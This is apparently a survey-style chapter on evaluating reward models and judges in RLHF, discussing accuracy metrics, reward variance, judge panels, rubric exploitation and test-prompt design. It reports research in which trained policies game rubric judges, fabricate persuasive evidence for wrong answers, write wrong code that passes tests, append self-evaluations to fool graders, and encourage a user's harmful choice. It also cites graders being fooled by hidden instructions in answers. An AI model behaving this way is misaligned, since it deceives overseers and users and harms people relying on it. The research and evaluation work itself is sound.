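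Wen and colleagues found little support for the idea that a reward model should be tested on responses from the policy one means to train. With the starting policy's own responses, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and policy results was 0.64 under best-of-*n*, lower than with RewardBench's mixed responses, and 0.65 under PPO, slightly higher. The prompts mattered more. The correlation with PPO results steadily weakened as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. Shang and colleagues saw a larger effect. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the prompts used in training, the correlation with policy results turned negative.

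Wen's breakdown by category is the most discouraging result for anyone worried about failures on particular kinds of prompts. Under best-of-*n*, the reward model's accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the policy's results on them. Under PPO the correlation was 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the maths results better (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, which is plausible because every update changes the same weights. A reward model's accuracy on medical questions may therefore poorly predict the quality of the policy's medical answers, even if its overall accuracy predicts overall performance tolerably well.

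The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance depends on how much the reward models differ in accuracy. Chen's ranged from chance to 77% accuracy, and Wen and colleagues damaged theirs on purpose. Developers usually choose between reward models only a few points apart, and other differences between those models can easily affect the policy more than accuracy does.

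### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied *generative* reward models, which are language models that write out a justification before choosing between two responses. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly identical accuracy: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences), 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on Frick's human preference data. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each, and the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

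The justifications suggest that this may be because a reward model can choose the better answer for a bad reason. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one answer is sympathetic while the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. An accuracy test counts this choice as correct, yet a policy trained on it could learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues also had a stronger model compare each justification with a reference. On HelpSteer3, the stronger model rejected the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

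Lai and colleagues trained policies on seven reward models. The reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.366 with the policies' average benchmark scores, compared with about 0.65 for accuracy on the other two benchmarks. The share of HelpSteer3 comparisons that a reward model got right for the right reason had a correlation of 0.947. With only seven reward models, one can change these results considerably. When RRM-32B is excluded, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for HelpSteer3 accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure.

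In this experiment, accuracy was a decent guide to six reward models but did not reveal the one disastrous failure. That finding is more useful than a generally weak correlation, but also more worrying. The stricter measure did reveal the failure and deserves a larger test. Lai and colleagues trained two of their reward models to do well on that measure, so the larger test should preferably use reward models that were not trained that way.

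### How far apart the scores are

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead to slow policy improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) traces this to low *reward variance*, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. When the spread is small, the objective is nearly flat, so policy-gradient training is slow.

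Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores the better response 1 point higher, and another scores it 0.1 points higher. Both have perfect accuracy. Policy-gradient training raises or lowers a response's probability according to how far its score is above or below the average, which is 0.5 points with the first reward model and 0.05 with the second. The policy therefore initially learns ten times more slowly with the second. A reward model that made some mistakes but scored good responses much higher than bad ones might well produce a better policy than the second in the same number of steps.

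Developers can fix a difference in overall scale by rescaling the scores, as Shang and colleagues did in each training batch. Rescaling doesn't help if the spread is small only on some prompts. For example, a reward model might give widely different scores to answers to coding questions but nearly equal scores to answers to medical ones. The policy would then improve at coding while its medical answers changed little.

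Variance may also explain part of Chen's paradox. On relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward models did. On factuality they gave less variable rewards, so variance can't explain all of the paradox.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues worked out what different errors do to a policy during training, using a simplified policy with one prompt and a finite list of responses. Each response *y* has a logit, a number that the policy exponentiates and rescales to get a probability. If the responses have nothing in common, so that a change to one logit leaves the others alone, policy-gradient training changes the logit of *y* at the rate

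$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the proxy reward and *V* is the policy's current average proxy reward. Two conditions have to hold for a response to be pushed up quickly: its score must be above average, and the policy must already write it fairly often.

The familiar *harmful* error is in region B, where a bad response scores higher than the best one. An error is *benign* if the response scores too high but still below the policy's average score, because the equation shows that training then pushes it down. The average only rises in this setting, so an error that leaves a response below the starting average generally stays harmless, unless it underrates the best response available. A benchmark would still count a mistake if it paired a response that should have scored −3 but scored −1 with one that should have scored −2 but scored −1.5.

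An error on an improbable response can be benign too, because the factor π(*y*) keeps its influence small. Shang and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of responses with starting probability *q*, and by at most Δ. Train one policy on each reward, from the same start, for a time *T*. The two policies' probabilities for any set of responses will differ by at most ε throughout, provided that

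$$q \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10L^2T}}$$

Here *L* is the length of the longest vector that the policy uses to represent a response. The exponential makes this condition very demanding. With *L* = 1 and the largest error the setting allows, Δ = 2, the set's starting probability must be below about one in 2.2 million for the policies to stay within 0.01 of each other up to *T* = 1. At *T* = 2 the limit is about one in 49 billion. *T* = 1 is not much training. A policy that began by writing two responses equally often, with scores of +1 and −1, would by then write the better one 72% of the time.

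The proof therefore provides no reassurance about a region that starts at 2%, like the one in the previous section's example. We can use the equation to estimate how long such a region takes to grow. If we treat the region as one response and everything else as another, with a gap of 2 points between their scores and no KL penalty, the region needs about 14 units of training time to go from 2% to half of all responses. If it started at 0.02%, it would need about 1,250, so the time needed is roughly inversely proportional to the region's starting share. In a real policy, the region would probably grow faster than this, because similar responses share features, and reinforcing one invented statistic makes others more likely.

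Surprisingly, the theory holds that some reward errors are *beneficial*. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a true reward of −1. The average reward starts at 0. With perfectly accurate rewards, the mediocre response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.4 and the best one's at 0.05, eight times more slowly. The policy soon produces little except the mediocre response. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has only a small advantage over the average, and the policy hardly ever produces that response.

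If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average drops to −0.9, the best response's logit grows at 0.095, and the mediocre one's shrinks. The policy then moves straight to the best response. This reward model can't tell mediocre responses from bad ones, which would lower its ranking accuracy, but the policy learns faster from it than from the true rewards. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The same reasoning shows a second harmful error, in which the reward model gives a common but bad response a middling score and the policy stalls on that response.

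Developers would find it hard to use such errors on purpose, because whether an error helps depends on how similar the responses are, and developers rarely know that. If a mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to produce it helps the policy learn the best one, so giving the mediocre response a low score can stop the policy from ever reaching the best.

Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. They compared giving half a point for each constraint with giving a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one. All-or-nothing rewards could teach both, but in the main example they did so in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. Many rubric-based rewards give partial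 credit, so a policy trained on them could also end up satisfying only the easier criteria.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a metric called *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a comparison as correct if the rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose the policy averages 1.0 and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. This counts as a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected response gets 1.4, it counts as a mistake under both. The metric requires some responses from the starting policy (they used ten per prompt) but no training.

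They tested it in the 156 runs mentioned earlier, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method. ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, stood in for the true reward. The table shows their published rank correlations between each metric and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would have lost by picking the reward model with the highest score.

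| Starting policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improved the correlation on the two Llama policies and barely changed it on the others. For Qwen the two metrics are nearly equal, probably because it was a base model with no instruction training. Its own responses scored so badly that rejected responses rarely fell below its average. The result about improbable responses suggests weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to write the responses. Shang and colleagues tried this, but it did not consistently help.

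None of these correlations is strong, as Shang and colleagues say. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 before one can confidently distinguish it from zero, and none in the table does. The accuracies also fell in a narrow range, from 78% to 86%. The improvement is promising, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Similar patterns did appear with another dataset, another stand-in for the truth, and a GPT model judging win rates.

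The results for InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model are more informative than any of the correlations, because its effect varied so much between policies. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, in the middle of the group. It raised the OLMo policy's true reward by 0.28, the most of all 13 reward models, and the larger Llama policy's by 0.22, the least. It lowered the smaller Llama policy's true reward by 1.95, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. It also lowered the Qwen policy's true reward by 0.97, while every other reward model raised it by at least 2. The runs were repeated three times and the results barely varied, so chance does not explain these differences. Ordinary accuracy could not have predicted them, because it is the same for every policy. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it also placed this reward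 model near the middle for the smaller Llama policy.

### When a score is enough

A reward-model score is good enough for rejecting weak candidates. Shang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, using ArmoRM to determine which response was right. Eleven of the 13 reward models scored between 60% and 74%. The other two were InternLM2's, at 47%, and one based on Gemma 2B, at 39%. A developer who rejected everything below 50% would have avoided both ruined policies, but would also have lost the Gemma model, which was second best for two of the four policies, and InternLM2's, which succeeded with OLMo. This is a reasonable trade because losing a good candidate usually does much less harm than ruining a policy.

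The same score did not help in choosing among the remaining eleven reward models. The most accurate of them produced the smallest gain on three of the four policies and tied for second smallest on the fourth. Some of these gaps are small, and ArmoRM has its own biases, but the results don't support picking the reward model at the top of the leaderboard.

How far the score can be trusted also depends on how the developer will use the reward model. Accuracy on prompts like those the policy will receive is a fair guide for best-of-*n* or for labelling a fixed set of pairs for DPO, but a much weaker one for a long policy-gradient run.

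A reward model's average score can hide poor performance in one subject. In Frick's tests of whether reward models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, InternLM2's larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 60% over five subjects, close to several of its rivals. It was right on 73% of maths pairs but only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing, so it would be a poor choice for training a coding assistant.

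Best-of-*n* sampling is a useful middle step between a ranking test and a full training run. Frick and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt and recorded how often the response the reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On coding problems, this accuracy fell for many reward models as candidates were added, which is overoptimisation without any training. With 32 candidates, best-of-*n* reaches a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, which they consider similar to the shift that PPO produces. But the candidates all come from the starting policy, so they will rarely include a response that it produces once in 10,000 attempts.

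## Choosing judges and prompts for testing the policy

Testing a trained policy takes a set of prompts and a judge to grade the responses, and a poor choice of either can hide a failure limited to one kind of prompt. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model will give high grades to responses that exploit those mistakes. A test set with three medical prompts can't reveal much about the policy's medical answers, however good the judge is.

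### Errors shared with the reward

The proxy reward is usually the easiest judge to use. Its average on prompts that the policy never trained on is not an independent check, because the reward model still has the same flaws.

The reweighting identity from earlier shows what a judge needs instead. Let $e_j$ be judge *j*'s error on a response, meaning the judge's score minus the true reward, and let *w* again be the factor by which training changed the response's probability. Then

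$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(w, e_j)$$

A judge can therefore make large errors and still measure the gain correctly on average, as long as the errors are unrelated to what training made more common. In the two-region example at τ = 0.5, training lowered the average true reward by 0.51, while the reward model's scores would show a gain of 1.01. A judge who overrated region B by 1 point instead of 3 would score region B the same as everything else and measure no change. A judge whose scores were wrong by 3 points at random would measure the true loss, given enough responses.

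A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a poor reference judge because it can learn the same biases. If the labellers liked flattery, both models will reward it. Researchers sometimes accept this overlap on purpose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which one "gold-standard judge" supplies the labels for training smaller judges and also evaluates the finished policies. The experiment is well controlled because the gold standard is the true reward by definition, but it can't detect the gold standard's own errors.

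### The available judges

Checking a response against a known outcome with code takes little compute and is unaffected by style, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to write programs (a different Wen from the one who tested reward-model accuracy). The training reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem, while the reference check used all the tests, about 34 per problem. Unit tests don't measure readability, and the trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow.

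Human experts can catch factual errors that code can't test for, but they are slow and expensive, and their accuracy depends on the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports an experiment in which attorneys recovered the correct quality order almost perfectly when they chose between pairs of answers, but barely recovered it when they scored answers with a rubric. Experts who apply the same rubric as the training reward also share errors with it, because neither accounts for what the rubric leaves out.

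Ordinary users know whether an answer was useful to them, but usually can't tell whether its medical or legal claims are true. Reward models are also often trained on these users' preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used one that was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, so testing its policy by Arena votes would repeat many of the same errors. Some users also reward advice that harms them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) simulated users who wanted an excuse for a bad decision, and rewarded policies for the users' predicted satisfaction. When an aspiring fashion model was thinking of smoking to stay thin, one trained policy replied "Go for it!", which a satisfaction rating would count as a success.

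A single language model can cheaply grade every response at every checkpoint. Eshuijs and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the training judge and GPT-4.1-mini as the reference judge, and checked the reference judge's scores against those of three human annotators. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B similarly graded policies trained against either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B is stronger than both training judges but belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so a mistake common to that family could affect both training and testing.

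### How much a panel adds

Using several models as judges should average out the quirks of each, but only if they make different mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled every item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never take the number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and clearly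 better on the other two. Human annotators were less correlated, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8.

Choosing judges from different companies may help less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Across all the frontier models in the paper, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, found a lower correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

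Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak judges. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three frontier judges alone (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before choosing a voting method.

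All of these correlations come from ordinary responses. The panel's usefulness for testing a policy depends on whether its errors are related to the training reward's errors on the responses that training made common, and measuring that requires a trained policy.

### A panel against the training judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own automatically generated rubric. In each domain they ran the training twice with identical settings, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) applying the rubrics and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The panel graded the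 same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score had to come from how the judges applied the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected. For each criterion *k* on each test prompt *i*, let $a_{i,k}$ be its weight. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Both are otherwise 0. The *exploitation rate* is

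$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} a_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} a_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second and fourth, while only two reject the third. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The third criterion does not count as exploitation because one panel member accepted it.

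With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

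The starting rate was 39% even though the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria before training. Agreement was high because most of it concerned criteria that the response obviously failed. By the panel's ratings, the starting policy met only about 29% of its criteria. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, so nearly a third of its credits would already have been wrong. An evaluator choosing a judge should look at how many of its credits are wrong, because the policy learns from those credits.

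The rise to 65% could also mean either that the policy was collecting more false credits or that it was running out of real improvements. If 39 of 100 new credits are false at first, and later there are still 39 false ones but only 21 real ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Either way, most of the apparent progress late in training was false, but determining whether the policy was getting worse also requires the panel's score at each checkpoint.

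### How the judges failed

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. One of their medical criteria illustrates all three groups. It requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which leads to hemodilution (thinner blood).

- In *partial compound* failures (36.0%), the judge gives full credit for part of a criterion, for example to a response that mentions the increase in plasma but never compares it with red cells.
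- In *implicit-as-explicit* failures (34.6%), the judge credits something the response never stated. The response might say that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the explanation.
- In *imprecise verification* (29.4%), the judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic, such as a paragraph about changes to the blood in pregnancy.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. The grading instructions already told both judges to withhold credit unless a response met every part of a criterion, so the errors did not come from a missing instruction. Splitting compound criteria would probably reduce the first group of errors. Language models classified the errors, including GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel.

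The evidence for the weak judge's failures is fairly secure, but the evidence for the strong judge's is less so. Medical and science experts had labelled responses from older models criterion by criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with those labels using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong judge scored about the same as the panel, with 80.2 and 80.1. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, these labels give no reason to think the panel is right, and some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own mistakes.

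### Checking progress without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then computed the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives those responses with the rubric in view ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average of

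$$\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}$$

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score over training at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that climb early and then level off will correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end. The gap therefore gave a warning in the weak-judge runs that the training score did not.

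Its limitation is that it measures progress towards the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint. This was the most successful medical run by the rubric, but judges who did not have the rubric assessed it very differently.

### With the rubric and without it

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare that run's final policy with its starting policy on 500 medical prompts. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the changes from repeating the comparison on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

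| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The trained policy met 42.5% of the criteria that rewarded content, up from 27.6%, while its score on the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses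 grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A better training judge still made the drop in quality smaller. In the rubric-free ratings, overall quality fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science after training with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. But the strong judge could not penalise faults that the rubric didn't cover.

### Whether to believe the rubric-free verdict

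The verdict should be taken seriously partly because the same models gave both answers. Differences between judges can't explain the reversal, so it must come from what the judges were asked. Each judge on the panel separately preferred the starting policy on 68–73% of prompts, and Mahmoud and colleagues showed them every pair of responses in both orders. The judges also favoured the shorter responses, whereas model judges usually prefer longer ones.

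"Rubric-free" here means only that the judges didn't see the rubric for the particular prompt. They still had general instructions to rate conciseness separately and pay special attention to factual correctness. Under these instructions, a response that lists many items but gets several wrong should score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The two policies differ in much this way, so the instruction, though sensible for medical advice, partly decides the result in advance. Judges with other instructions might have rated the trained policy higher.

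Scores for factual correctness also depend on length. A response scores 7 with no errors, 5 with one or two, 3 with three or four, and 1 with five or more. If a tenth of all claims are false, an answer with ten claims has one error and scores 5, while an equally reliable answer with thirty claims has three errors and scores 3. This may well have happened in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. When they followed the same prompts through training, meeting more of the content criteria was correlated with more false claims (0.20) but not with a higher share of false claims (−0.01). Three false statements are still worse for a patient than one, but a policy that makes too many claims needs a different fix from one whose claims have become less accurate.

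The replication on HealthBench was weaker. On the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the rubric-free judges preferred the starting policy 57% of the time, and the two methods agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original medical prompts. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults (22.5%), which may be why the methods conflicted less there.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is a set of models, which may share mistakes with the training judges, and that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational. They also trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. The human experts labelled only individual criteria, and no human compared the two policies. The reversal is strong evidence that the rubric score had stopped tracking overall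 quality, but much weaker evidence of how much worse the trained policy would be for users.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that rubric scores are a poor way to decide which of two answers is better overall. In *CriterAlign* (2026), where the task was to predict which of two pieces of code people would choose, scoring each piece separately against a rubric and adding up the points was right about half the time. A more elaborate method that compared the two pieces on each criterion reached 66.3%. Rubrics remain useful for finding out what changed. An evaluator who has the resources for both rubrics and pairwise comparisons should use both, and first read the prompts on which they conflict.

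### Length and style

According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), earlier work has found that models comparing two answers are sensitive to the order of the answers, reward length unless someone controls for it, and favour their own writing. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares experts' rubric scores with their preferences, warns that experts may choose between answers so quickly partly because they too use shortcuts, such as favouring the longer one. If a reward model is trained on such choices and a policy is trained on that reward model, both the reward model and a judge with the same bias would rate the policy as improved, whether or not its answers were better.

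Order is the easiest of these biases to deal with, because evaluators can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. For length, developers often just tell the judge not to let it influence the evaluation, as the standard comparison prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does. Evaluators should test whether this instruction works, for example by padding some responses with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the verdicts change.

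They can also compare pairs of similar length. Suppose the trained policy wins 70% of all comparisons but only 50% of those where the two answers differ in length by less than a tenth. Then length accounts for the apparent gain, either because the judge likes long answers or because the longer answers really are more helpful. The padding test helps to distinguish these two explanations. When a policy's answers have nearly tripled in length, as in the medical run above, few pairs will be of similar length, and any statistical correction has to extrapolate from them. Reporting the win rate alongside the change in length is then better than relying on a single adjusted number.

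Some style effects are closer to manipulation. *SoK* cites an experiment in which instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders. A policy can develop similar behavior without anyone attacking it. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which policies learned to append long self-evaluations to their answers, which fooled the judge. Evaluators can search for text that addresses the grader and remove it before judging.

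### Whether people can settle it

When model judges disagree, the obvious solution is to ask people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people judge the responses of an optimised policy. They trained one policy to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, three judgments on each of 1,000 answers would cost up to $9,000, and doctors or lawyers would charge far more.

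After RLHF, people approved of the policies' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people misjudged the output, and how often they approved of wrong output on problems that the policy failed both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong output approved |
|---|---|---|
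| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

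This paper became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with its training. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable as a result. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the policy learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose.

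These corrections badly weaken the claim about ordinary RLHF, at least for the stories. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, but a developer who found such a fault would normally fix it. Chandna and colleagues retrained only the version that used the Arena reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

The criticism has much less bearing on the human judges. The readers approved of 41–47% of the wrong answers in the table even before RLHF, so the later training can't explain those errors. A policy rewarded for plausible arguments then misled them more often, whether or not the reward was realistic. Because their error rate rose after training, any check of a judge's error rate has to include responses from the trained policy, not just the starting one.

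People with more time can do better. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Settling the medical disagreement would take physicians with time and reference books, comparing the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods gave a clear majority verdict, the trained policy won under the rubric and the starting policy won with the rubric-free judges. The physicians would only need to read a sample of those 304, plus a smaller random sample of the rest in case the model judges agree with each other and are wrong.

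### Choosing the prompts

*Held-out* prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, but the policy never trains on them. They guard against memorised answers but not against faults in the source, because their rubrics usually come from the same process as the training rubrics and leave out the same things.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also graded 1,000 HealthBench conversations at successive checkpoints, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the strong-judge policy kept nearly all of its gain. This result is persuasive because the prompts, rubrics and judge all differed from those in training. If the HealthBench results had differed from the panel's, it would have been hard to tell which of those changes was responsible, so it is useful for some tests to change only one thing at a time.

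A single outside test may not be enough. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models in three simulated settings and measured how much more harmfully each behaved towards users who wanted bad advice than towards other users. Larger models were less harmful when the policy played a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more harmful when it was a general assistant giving advice or discussing politics (0.81 and 0.72). Testing only the therapist would have suggested that size makes a policy safer. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict the harm, so evaluators can't assume that a standard benchmark covers the behaviour their reward encourages.

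Prompts also have to cover each region of interest. If medical questions are 2% of what users ask, a random sample of 500 prompts will contain only about ten. An evaluator can instead set a quota for each region and then weight the results by how common that region is. Suppose the trained policy wins on 62% of 200 general prompts and 35% of 200 medical ones. The simple average is 48.5%, which looks like a slight decline, but with weights of 98% and 2% the overall win rate is 61.5%. Both the weighted average and the 35% belong in the results. How large each quota should be depends on the size of the failure the evaluator wants to detect.

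Evaluators can't directly set a quota for a behaviour that appears in the responses, such as flattery, because nobody knows in advance which prompts will produce it. They can instead choose prompts that invite the behaviour and matched prompts that don't. Eshuijs and colleagues drew half their prompts from users whose satisfaction was a bad guide to their interests and half from other users. Where the original data contained too little contrast, they had a model rewrite some messages to sound more or less eager for approval while keeping the content. Comparing the two halves shows whether a policy has learned to exploit particular users or has become worse for everyone. A large difference doesn't show how often the problem will arise in use, because the evaluator chose the mix of prompts.

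Some prompts should stay unused until the end. If a team grades 20 checkpoints on the same prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it is doing a small version of best-of-*n* sampling against its reference judge. Luck and the judge's errors will both inflate the winning score. Rescoring that checkpoint on the unused prompts, drawn from the same regions, removes the luck, but finding the errors requires a judge who had no part in choosing the checkpoint.

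## Measuring drift across training checkpoints

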